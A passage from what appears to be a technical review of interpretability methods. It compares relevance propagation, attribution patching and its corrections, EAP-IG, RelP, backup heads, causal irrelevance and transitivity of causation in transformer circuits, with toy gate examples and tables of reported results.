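where a_i is its activation and the coefficient ρ_i gathers what the components in layer l pass back to it. The rules for each kind of layer aim at conservation, meaning that

Σ_i R_i (layer l − 1) = Σ_j R_j (layer l)

If a unit has relevance 6 and its value is the sum of inputs 4 and 2, those inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual rules for handling nonlinear steps in transformers. These rules treat the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals, they give each signal half the relevance.

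Conservation guarantees that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but not that removing a component with a score of 4 lowers the output by 4. The AND gate Y = AB and the OR gate Y = A + B − AB from the previous sections illustrate this when both inputs rise together from 0 on the counterfactual prompt to 1 on the clean prompt.

| Score of input A | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
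| Noising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, gradient on the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient on the counterfactual run | 0 | 1 |
| Conductance | ½ | ½ |

The conductances of A and B add up to the total effect of 1 in both gates. They also hide the difference between the gates completely, and ½ is not the result of any patching experiment on A. Attribution patching gets all four effects exactly right, because each gate is a straight line in A when B is fixed, but its scores for A and B add up to 2 or to 0. So the method whose scores add up fails to predict the interventions here, and the method that predicts them has scores that don't add up. (The table also shows that an accurate gradient estimate is no evidence against interaction.)

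Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) with the highest conductance and ablated them one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the score, while gradient times activation, which satisfies no sum rule, had a correlation of 0.92. They regard this as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is almost the same as computing a gradient. That is a fair defence if the aim is to share out credit for a prediction. Conductance also did better when they used the scores to choose filters for training new classifiers. With five filters, accuracy over four tasks was 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation. But if the aim is to predict what removing one filter would do, the ablation test measures the right quantity, and gradient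 times activation did better on it.

Relevance propagation rules can also exclude an effect by design. If they treat attention weights as constants, no relevance flows back through queries and keys, so a component that affects the output only by changing those weights would receive none.

### Newer scores: EAP-IG and RelP

Two recent methods combine these ideas with patching. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, scores the connection from a component u to a later component v, and researchers use such scores to assemble circuits. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

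score = (u − u*)ᵀ (1/T) Σ_i ∂m(x* + ((i − ½)/T)(x − x*))/∂v

Here u and u* are the upstream component's activations on the two prompts, m is the output metric, and the sum runs over T inputs spaced between the prompts x* and x. The original method took the gradients at the ends of the T intervals. Taking them at the midpoints requires no extra computation and makes the numerical error shrink as 1/T² instead of 1/T.

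EAP-IG moves the whole input along the path, so a few passes score every edge at once. The drawback is that other components move along with the one being scored. If A and B in the AND gate both follow the input, A's connection gets ½ again, however many steps the experimenter uses. Integrating the gradient while moving *only* the patched activation from a to a + δ gives the exact patching effect, but it needs a separate set of runs for each component.

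RelP uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient ρ from relevance propagation. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a backward pass that follows the modified rules. Conservation concerns a_i ρ_i, but RelP multiplies ρ_i by the difference between two activations, so conservation no longer applies to the resulting scores.

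Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation much less for attention outputs. All the pairs swapped the two names, and interactions nearly disappear on this version of the task, as the previous section showed. It's therefore unclear how well RelP would match exact patching with three unrelated names.

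### Where the error comes from

Attribution patching leaves out the curvature of M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that this curvature depends on the whole path from the patched component to the score, so it can't be estimated from the component alone, for example from a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the local activation function, and the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they used the local curvature to correct the estimates, the error rose above 750%.

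They propose measuring the network's curvature along the direction of the patch. Their reliability score is

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. For M(a) = a² with a = 1 and δ = 2, it is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, and the error is indeed as large as the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, provided that the higher-order terms are small as well.

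Computing the score takes one Hessian-vector product, Hδ, which a program gets by differentiating the gradient along δ. This avoids building the whole matrix H, which would be enormous. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate gives a corrected one. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

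They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
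| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Zhang and Wang state in the text that the one-step correction reduces error by 72–90% for attention heads, but only one of the fourteen model and task combinations in their main comparison reaches 72%. On Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error.

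More steps should bring the estimate steadily closer to the exact effect, but for factual recall on Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction leaves an error of 40.7%, and integrating the gradient along the same path in ten steps leaves 40.6%. Since two different methods leave almost the same error, the cause may be something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the intervention they estimate and the one the researchers measured.

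The correction can still raise the rank of an important component that attribution patching underestimates. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by exact patching on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score of 1.32 flags the estimate as unreliable, and the correction moves the head up to 12th. The score is noisier as a general detector of bad estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

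It's also doubtful that the correction is worth the computation. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes for correcting a component, whereas patching it exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. Even if all the components shared the first two passes, each would need its own final backward pass. They also report that correcting only the flagged components achieves 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. The source of this saving is unclear, because the numerator of R̃ is twice the correction, so anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. For a flagged head, exact patching looks like the better choice.

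### Learning from a few exact measurements

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed that most of attribution patching's errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method exactly patches a small sample of components, chosen to cover both high and low estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the rest of the patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

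They tested this on Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17–26% lower than when they spent the same computing time only checking the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain is mostly in measuring the many small ones more accurately. The sample has to be representative, since the average error nearly doubled on IOI when they took the median error from the *largest* estimates instead and applied it to the rest.

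Errors can also recur across prompts. If the estimate of a head's effect is too low on a few measured prompts, it is probably too low on other prompts for the same task, so researchers can correct the head's average estimate without measuring the other prompts. This correction reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in the IOI result, because they had calibrated the correction on heads with large estimates.

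### Two scores on a reward model

The gap between a sum rule and an intervention also shows up in models that matter for safety. A reward model scores answers, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that it scores highly. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two ways of attributing those scores in two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so it splits into one term per layer part:

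r = w · h_embed + Σ (w · attn + w · mlp) + b

where w holds the weights of the reward head, b is a constant, h_embed is the initial embedding, and attn and mlp are what each attention and MLP layer adds to the stream. This is direct contribution in the sense of the first section. Apart from the final normalisation step, the terms add up to the reward exactly.

By this measure, the late layers contribute most. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 answer pairs for every model and quality that Nadaf tabulated. Nadaf then patched each of the 64 attention and MLP layers, replacing its activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected one. For Skywork on helpfulness, MLP layers 31, 30 and 29 made the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching had the largest effects at MLP layers 0 and 1 and attention layer 0 (30.31,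 11.53 and 6.09). The mean rank correlation between direct contribution and patching effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

Nadaf patched only one answer pair per quality (helpfulness, correctness and safety) in each model, so the sample is tiny. The six resulting correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. The early layers don't always have the largest patching effects; for Skywork on correctness, attention layers 11, 9 and 14 did.

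Some disagreement between the two scores is unavoidable because one measures what a layer itself writes into the sum, and the other measures how the reward changes when the layer's activation changes. An early layer can write almost nothing along w and still supply information that every later layer uses.

Nadaf explains the weak patching effects of the late MLP layers by redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. This can't be right for the last MLP layer, because only the normalisation step and the reward head come after it, so no other component can react to the patch. That layer may write a similar amount for both answers, so swapping the two changes little. The large early effects also need caution. For helpfulness, the average gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers was 6.4, and patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by nearly five times as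 much. Two answers to the same question differ in most of their words, so this patch probably disrupts the processing of the whole text instead of isolating what makes one answer more helpful. Neither score is a reliable substitute for the other, but six comparisons with loosely matched pairs can't establish how much they usually differ.

### Choosing what to patch

Gradient scores are a good basis for choosing which components to intervene on. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of their estimated effects, then patch them exactly, starting from the top, which exposes false positives. To look for false negatives, they patch random subsets of the components that the ranking left out and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the effect any of them could still have. This check can miss some false negatives because positive and negative effects within a subset can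 cancel. But it can reveal components that have a real effect and a gradient near zero, which the ranking alone would miss.

The number of exact measurements needed varies widely by task. Zhang and colleagues tested MLP layers in Gemma-2-9B and needed 32 exact measurements per layer on subject-verb agreement, 2,416 on IOI and 5,664 on factual recall to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. When there are few components to test, there is little reason to estimate their effects. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so 1,024 extra forward passes give the exact effect of every head on a prompt pair.

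## Does a component with no measured effect count as irrelevant?

Searches like these find near-zero effects for most of a network's components, and researchers usually drop those components from the explanation. But each null result comes from one kind of change to the component, on one set of prompts, with the rest of the network in one particular state. In the theory of causation, calling a component irrelevant is a much stronger claim than reporting a null result of this kind.

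### No effect in any context

Galles and Pearl published axioms for causal irrelevance in 1997, and Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, added to them. X is causally irrelevant to Y, given Z, if

Y(x, z, w) = Y(x′, z, w)

for all values x and x′ of X, all values z of Z, and all values w of *any* set W of other variables, including the empty set. The equality must also hold under all background conditions, which for a network means on every prompt. So X is irrelevant only if changing it never alters Y while Z stays fixed, whatever else the experimenter holds fixed.

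A single ablation covers very few of the contexts in which a component could have an effect. If X is one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and each of the other 143 can be either intact or ablated, there are at least 2¹⁴³ contexts per prompt, or about 10⁴³. The usual experiment tests only the one in which all the other heads are intact.

The difference matters when researchers combine results. One of the axioms, left intersection, covers two variables that are each irrelevant while the other stays fixed:

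if (X ↛ Y | Z, W) and (W ↛ Y | Z, X), then (X, W ↛ Y | Z)

The crossed arrow stands for "is causally irrelevant to". In the proof, changing X from x to x′ while W stays at w leaves Y the same. Then changing W from w to w′ while X stays at x′ also leaves Y the same. So changing both leaves Y the same.

Two null ablations don't justify the same conclusion. In the OR gate, with inputs A and B both on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, but switching off both turns off the output. The axiom is sound, but its premises are false here because A decides the output whenever B is off. The second step of the proof corresponds to switching B off when A is already off, which neither ablation tested.

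A null result for a group of variables doesn't show that its members are irrelevant either. Under the strict definition, every member of an irrelevant group is irrelevant, but a single test with no effect doesn't establish that the group is irrelevant. If Y = A − B and both inputs go from 1 to 0 together, Y stays at 0, even though changing only one of them would change Y.

The strict definition is also hard to meet in practice, because almost any change to a component of a trained network moves the output slightly. A useful claim needs a tolerance, for instance that changing the component never moves the logit difference by more than ε. The two-step proof then shows only that if each of k components stays within ε in every setting of the others, changing all of them moves the logit difference by at most kε. This bound can be large even when ε is small. For example, the drop of 1.44 from ablating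 all 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, with the circuit intact, averages only about 0.012 per head.

### What the wiring rules out

Researchers can prove some irrelevance claims without running the network. Bonet shows that if the causal graph has no directed path from X to Y that avoids Z, then X is irrelevant to Y given Z, meaning that X cannot influence Y while Z stays fixed.

Few components in a transformer can be ruled out for lacking a path to the output. A component can't affect earlier layers or earlier token positions, and heads in the same layer can't affect each other. In the last layer, a head's output at an earlier position can't affect the prediction at the final position, because no later attention layer can move it there. But every head also writes to the residual stream at the final position, so all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a path to the logits.

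A path from a component to the output doesn't prove that the component influences the output, though. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender, so there is a path from gender to the prediction. But in the paper's hypothetical cohort, gender carries no information about grades, so an optimal predictor need not respond to it. For nearly every component in a transformer, we can't tell from the wiring whether it influences the output, and have to run experiments to find out.

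### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to explain why those experiments miss causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, which makes this a case of overdetermination. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time.

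In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the empty space. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so removing her throw again makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, even though her throw caused it to break and Billy's didn't.

In Mueller's version of overdetermination in a network, two neurons both activate a later component, and either one alone brings it close to its maximum. Suppose the later component computes the logistic function of 6(A + B) − 3, where A and B are 1 when the neurons are on and 0 when they are off. Its value is 0.05 with both neurons off, 0.95 with one on and almost 1 with both on. When both are on, ablating either neuron lowers the value by about 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.95. A search that discards neurons with individual effects below 0.1 would discard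 both.

The two neurons may do different jobs. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and both would always be active on a narrow set of questions about countries. More varied prompts would activate one without the other. Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and injecting high activations when it isn't. This works in the OR gate because switching on A in the counterfactual run turns on the output.

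But a component can matter and still have no measured effect in either direction. Suppose a gate turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on. All three are on in the clean run and off in the counterfactual run, so switching a single input in either run doesn't change the output. Each input still determines the output when exactly one of the other two is on, but only an experiment that changes two inputs at once will reveal this.

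Mueller says that in cases of preemption, ordinary ablation would find the component that produces the effect and miss only its backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If the backup makes up for all of the loss, as Billy's rock does, ablation misses both components.

He conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption. He noted that when several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

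A possible example from outside language is Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated Geneformer's sparse autoencoder features in pairs and in threes, mostly choosing features linked to the same biological process. Ablating a pair had about 74% of the sum of the effects of ablating each feature separately, and ablating three had 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases with group size.

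Ablating redundant parts together, as in the OR gate, does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, whereas a joint effect below the sum is typical of an AND gate. Only 7 of 5,000 measured responses in Kendiukhov's triplet experiments exceeded the sum, which suggests little overdetermination among the eight triplets tested.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Mueller's examples of preemption were cases of self-repair, in which later components change to compensate for the removal of an earlier one. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the backup name mover heads of the IOI circuit. The next year, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated a layer of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of its time. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*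 (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to the normalisation step and partly to a few MLP neurons, and concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

More recent work gives a way to look for backups systematically. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compare what happens when they ablate a component in the intact model with what happens when they ablate it after removing a known set of primary components S. For a candidate u, the score is

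growth = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where z₀ is the list of logits from the intact model and the subscripts show what the experimenters have ablated. E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives them and averaged over prompts. A backup should have a small effect at first and a large one once S has gone. A component that is important in both conditions gets a score near zero, and so does one that never matters.

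There is a proof that no score based on a component's own measurements in the intact model can reliably tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Consider an OR gate with inputs A and B. When both are on, B has an activation of 1, a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. An active component with no connection to the output has the same three values. Better gradients wouldn't help, because B affects the output only when A is off.

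On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ablating the three primary name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether their score could pick out those eight heads among 141 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

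| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* (a version that corrects for cancellation), intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. With these sets as S, the area fell to 0.40 on average, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

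These figures depend on labels from Wang and colleagues, which give some measures an advantage over others. The highest area in the comparisons, 0.971, came from a measure close to the one originally used to identify the backups. A freezing test does not rely on these labels. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not compensate. Freezing their eight top-ranked heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.57 for the eight known backups.

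The evidence is weaker outside this example. The score agreed in direction with a freezing measure in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads it selected did more to complete a circuit than random heads, and in five of the eight they also did more than the model's next-best induction heads. The method also needs a primary set, so it can't find a backup for a component that nobody has identified.

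Some behaviours have no obvious backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (July 2026) studied how four models of up to 4 billion parameters choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a living noun such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a non-living one such as "storm". They ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG, the path-averaged gradient method from the previous section. Ablating the top 20 connections removed more than 90% of the contrast between the two kinds of prompt in every model, and ablating other sets of 20 did no comparable damage.

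Punzo and colleagues then deleted the circuit they had identified, searched again, and found no strong backup. The collapse after 20 ablations is probably better evidence against a backup than the second search, since a backup that could take over would have prevented the collapse. Neither result rules out a backup that works only on other kinds of sentence.

### Repair, or a standing counterweight?

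Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components behave the same way with or without ablation, and that ablation only makes this behavior visible. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that a component switches on in response to damage.

They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the answer. Let a(x) be such a neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Instead of simply deleting the neuron, they set it to

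a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The dose λ is +1 in the normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, usually one that nobody chose. Suppose the neuron is at 5 on a true statement and at 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2, so a(λ) = 4 + λ, and setting the neuron to zero means λ = −4. Zero is four times as far below the midpoint as the neuron's value on the false statement. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over balanced data would put λ near 0. Two researchers could therefore both report ablating this neuron after making very different changes to it, and the later components would respond differently.

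At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction r contributed to the correct answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

They call r a counterweight if the slope γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = −1, 0 and +1 also predicted the contributions at ±½, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. They chose the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

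The slope measures how much of the neuron's signal reaches the answer through r. A counterweight is therefore an indirect route with a negative effect, as in the earlier example of a component with a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9. Ablating that component removes both effects, so the output hardly changes, which can look as if another component had compensated for the loss.

This account also fits much of what Gong and colleagues found. The known backups were already active before any ablation, contributing 0.57, and their contribution grew steadily as more primary heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

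They haven't shown that this explains all self-repair. Their main evidence comes from one task with one-word answers, and the straight line fails beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off. They tested so few values of λ inside the range that other smooth curves would fit too. Still, their results cast doubt on treating a small ablation effect followed by changes in later components as evidence of a dedicated repair mechanism. Neither account makes the ablated component irrelevant, because preventing the later component from changing will reveal the effect it hides, whether it is a backup or a counterweight.

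### Holding later components fixed

Philosophers handle preemption in a similar way. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, as it didn't in the actual event, Suzy's throw makes a difference again. The fact held fixed is called a witness. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October, apply this to activation patching. Their procedure for noising is:

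1. Run the clean and counterfactual prompts and save the activations.
2. Choose a set of components M to patch, and a set of witnesses W from the components downstream of M.
3. Run the clean prompt again with M at its counterfactual values and W at its clean values. Everything else recomputes as usual.
4. Record how far the logit difference falls.
5. Repeat with other choices of M and W, and average the results.

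The quantity in step 4 is

Y(x, W(x)) − Y(x, M(x′), W(x))

where x is the clean prompt and x′ the counterfactual one. A component's own score comes from comparing sets that contain it with sets of the same size that don't. Without this, components that happened to land in large sets would get credit for the size of the set.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gives the primary name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups look about five times as important. After averaging over sets and witnesses, the primaries have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The ranking reverses partly because some sampled sets contain a primary head together with its backups, so nothing is left to compensate. In other samples the backups are witnesses, so they stay at the modest level they have in the intact model and can't compensate either.

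Witnesses alone can't handle simultaneous overdetermination. In the OR gate, B doesn't depend on A, so holding B at its clean value keeps the output on when A is patched. The experimenter has to patch both inputs to change the output.

Holding too many witnesses fixed also causes problems, because an early head may influence the answer only through later heads, as the duplicate token heads do. Fixing all of those later heads would block the influence the experimenter wants to measure. A large effect measured with witnesses shows what a component could do if certain others didn't react, which may be very different from its effect in the working model.

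### Ranking heads in groups

Averaging over enough sets takes too many runs for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a faster method, JuntaLearner. It gives every head a number that controls its chance of being in a sampled set. Each training step samples several sets, patches them, and uses gradients to raise the numbers for heads that increase the effect. The sets shrink over time, from 20 heads to 1 in the default settings for GPT-2 small. The final ranking comes from the gradients accumulated during training.

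Two new measures test the resulting circuits. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit, as a fraction of the damage from patching every candidate head:

kill = [Y(nothing patched) − Y(circuit patched)] / [Y(nothing patched) − Y(all heads patched)]

with each Y averaged over prompts. It can exceed 1, because patching more heads sometimes does less damage. "Net" subtracts the harm to other tasks. The researchers cap the circuit's kill score on its own task at 1, then subtract the average kill score of the same heads on the other tasks, counting any improvement as zero. If a circuit has a kill score of 0.8 on its own task and 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four others, its net score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A circuit that breaks everything scores near zero.

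They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones.

| Method | Mean kill | Mean net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
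| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, learns a ranking but does so by patching everything outside the circuit. Here, exact noising and the two edge methods rank heads by signed effect, so heads that oppose the correct answer come last.

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely ahead of exact noising. Its lead is larger in the top row, but the researchers chose those settings using the same scores that the table reports, which inflates the lead. JuntaLearner's main advantage over exact noising is speed on large models. On the slowest Llama task, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact noising took 97. On the two smaller models, exact noising was faster.

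The table also gives little evidence about witnesses, because the default settings for all three models use none. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but on Qwen3 it improved the net score and reduced the kill score. Patching heads in groups seems to matter more, since in all three models training on shrinking sets gave better predicted scores than training on single heads throughout.

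With exact noising, single-head scores do nearly as well on average, which is mildly reassuring for researchers who want a list of important heads. But this average result doesn't justify calling a particular low-scoring head irrelevant, as the name movers' score of 0.14 shows.

### What a bounded claim needs

No single test detects every hidden cause. The table below shows the results of four tests on toy circuits in which the output changes by 0 or 1. In the preemption circuit, the backup turns on only when the clean signal is present and the primary is off. In the cancellation circuit, a later component subtracts whatever the source adds.

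| Component tested | Noising | Denoising | Noising, others held at clean values | Noising jointly with one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate, either input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption, the primary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption, the backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancellation, the source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-out-of-three gate, any input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary noising gives zero in every row. Denoising detects two of the five and needs only one more run per prompt pair, so there's little reason to omit it. Joint ablation detects all but the cancellation, which can be detected by holding the later component fixed. Joint ablation is harder in real networks because the experimenter has to choose the right component to ablate alongside the first.

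A claim of irrelevance is therefore credible only if it includes a limit on the size of the effect and the conditions under which that limit holds. A researcher might say that, on a stated distribution of IOI sentences and counterfactuals, changing a particular head moves the logit difference by less than 0.05 on 95% of prompts, in both patching directions, with the name movers intact or ablated. Other researchers can then check the claim or look for exceptions. The limit should apply to individual prompts as well as to the mean, because a head that raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest can have an average effect of zero. It should also be stricter when the researcher plans to discard more components, since many small effects can add up.

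Random sampling can limit how often a component has an effect that the researcher missed. If none of 300 randomly chosen contexts produces an effect above the threshold, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such contexts would. But the contexts that matter may be rarer than that. If the researcher ablates a random 10 of the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small in each context, only about one context in 4,000 will have all three primary name movers removed. Ablating half the heads each time would remove all three in about one context in eight, but the model might no longer be able to do the task.

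It makes more sense to choose some contexts deliberately, starting by removing components already known to play a role in the behaviour. Testing every pair is also realistic for small models such as GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776, and neither figure includes MLP neurons or learned features, so for larger models a claim of irrelevance will nearly always rest on a chosen sample of contexts.

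## If A affects B and B affects the output, does A affect the output?

If one experiment shows that component A changes component B, and another shows that B changes the output, it doesn't follow that A changes the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked only because of the boulder, and he would have died if he hadn't ducked. But he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the boulder made no difference to whether he survived.

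Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* (2017), write the story as two equations:

Duck = Boulder

Dies = Boulder and not Duck

The hiker dies if we stop him from ducking while the boulder is rolling. If we remove the boulder instead, he lives, as he did in the original story, because we have removed both the danger and his reason to duck.

### Is causation transitive?

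"Taller than" is a transitive relation, meaning that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E wouldn't have happened without C. The hiker example shows that this relation isn't transitive. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this, but in 1973 he defined causation as a *chain* of dependences, which makes causation transitive by definition.

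Lewis's reason was preemption, where a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause hadn't. In an example from Hitchcock (2001), a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have fired instead. But it does depend on the bullet in flight, since by then the supervisor has no reason to fire, and the bullet in flight depends on the trainee. Lewis's chain of dependence therefore gives the right answer, that the trainee killed the victim.

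Lewis's definition makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. It also fails to count either throw as a cause when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, because no chain of dependences leads from either throw to the broken glass. Hitchcock and most later writers have given up transitivity. Hall at first called it a "bedrock datum" and preferred to give up the principle that dependence is enough for causation, but he later changed his mind.

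Beckers and Vennekens make transitivity conditional. They propose that if D depends on C and E depends on D, then C causes E exactly when E also depends on C. They explain the exceptions with a principle of asymmetry, under which an event is a cause only if its absence would not also have been a cause. In an example from McDermott that shows the principle's appeal, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. A chain leads from the bite through the left hand to the explosion. But without the bite, an equally good chain would have led from its absence through the right hand to the explosion.

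Activation patching measures dependence, and nobody in this dispute claims that dependence is transitive. An auditor who wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute about the word "cause". But the auditor can't work this out by chaining two patching results, one for A's effect on B and one for B's effect on the output.

### Two numerical failures

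A can affect B, and B can affect the output Y, without A affecting Y. This can happen in two ways. Suppose B = A and Y = B − A. A's direct effect on Y exactly cancels its effect through B, so changing A doesn't change Y. Now suppose A is 0 or 1, B = 5 + 3A, and Y is 1 if B is greater than 2 and 0 otherwise. The only path from A to Y is through B, but B is always 5 or 8 unless an experimenter overwrites it, so Y is 1 for both values of A.

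| Experiment | B = A, Y = B − A | B = 5 + 3A, Y = 1 if B > 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change A from 0 to 1: change in B | +1 | +3 |
| Set B to 0 while A is 1: change in Y | −1 | −1 |
| Change A from 0 to 1: change in Y | 0 | 0 |
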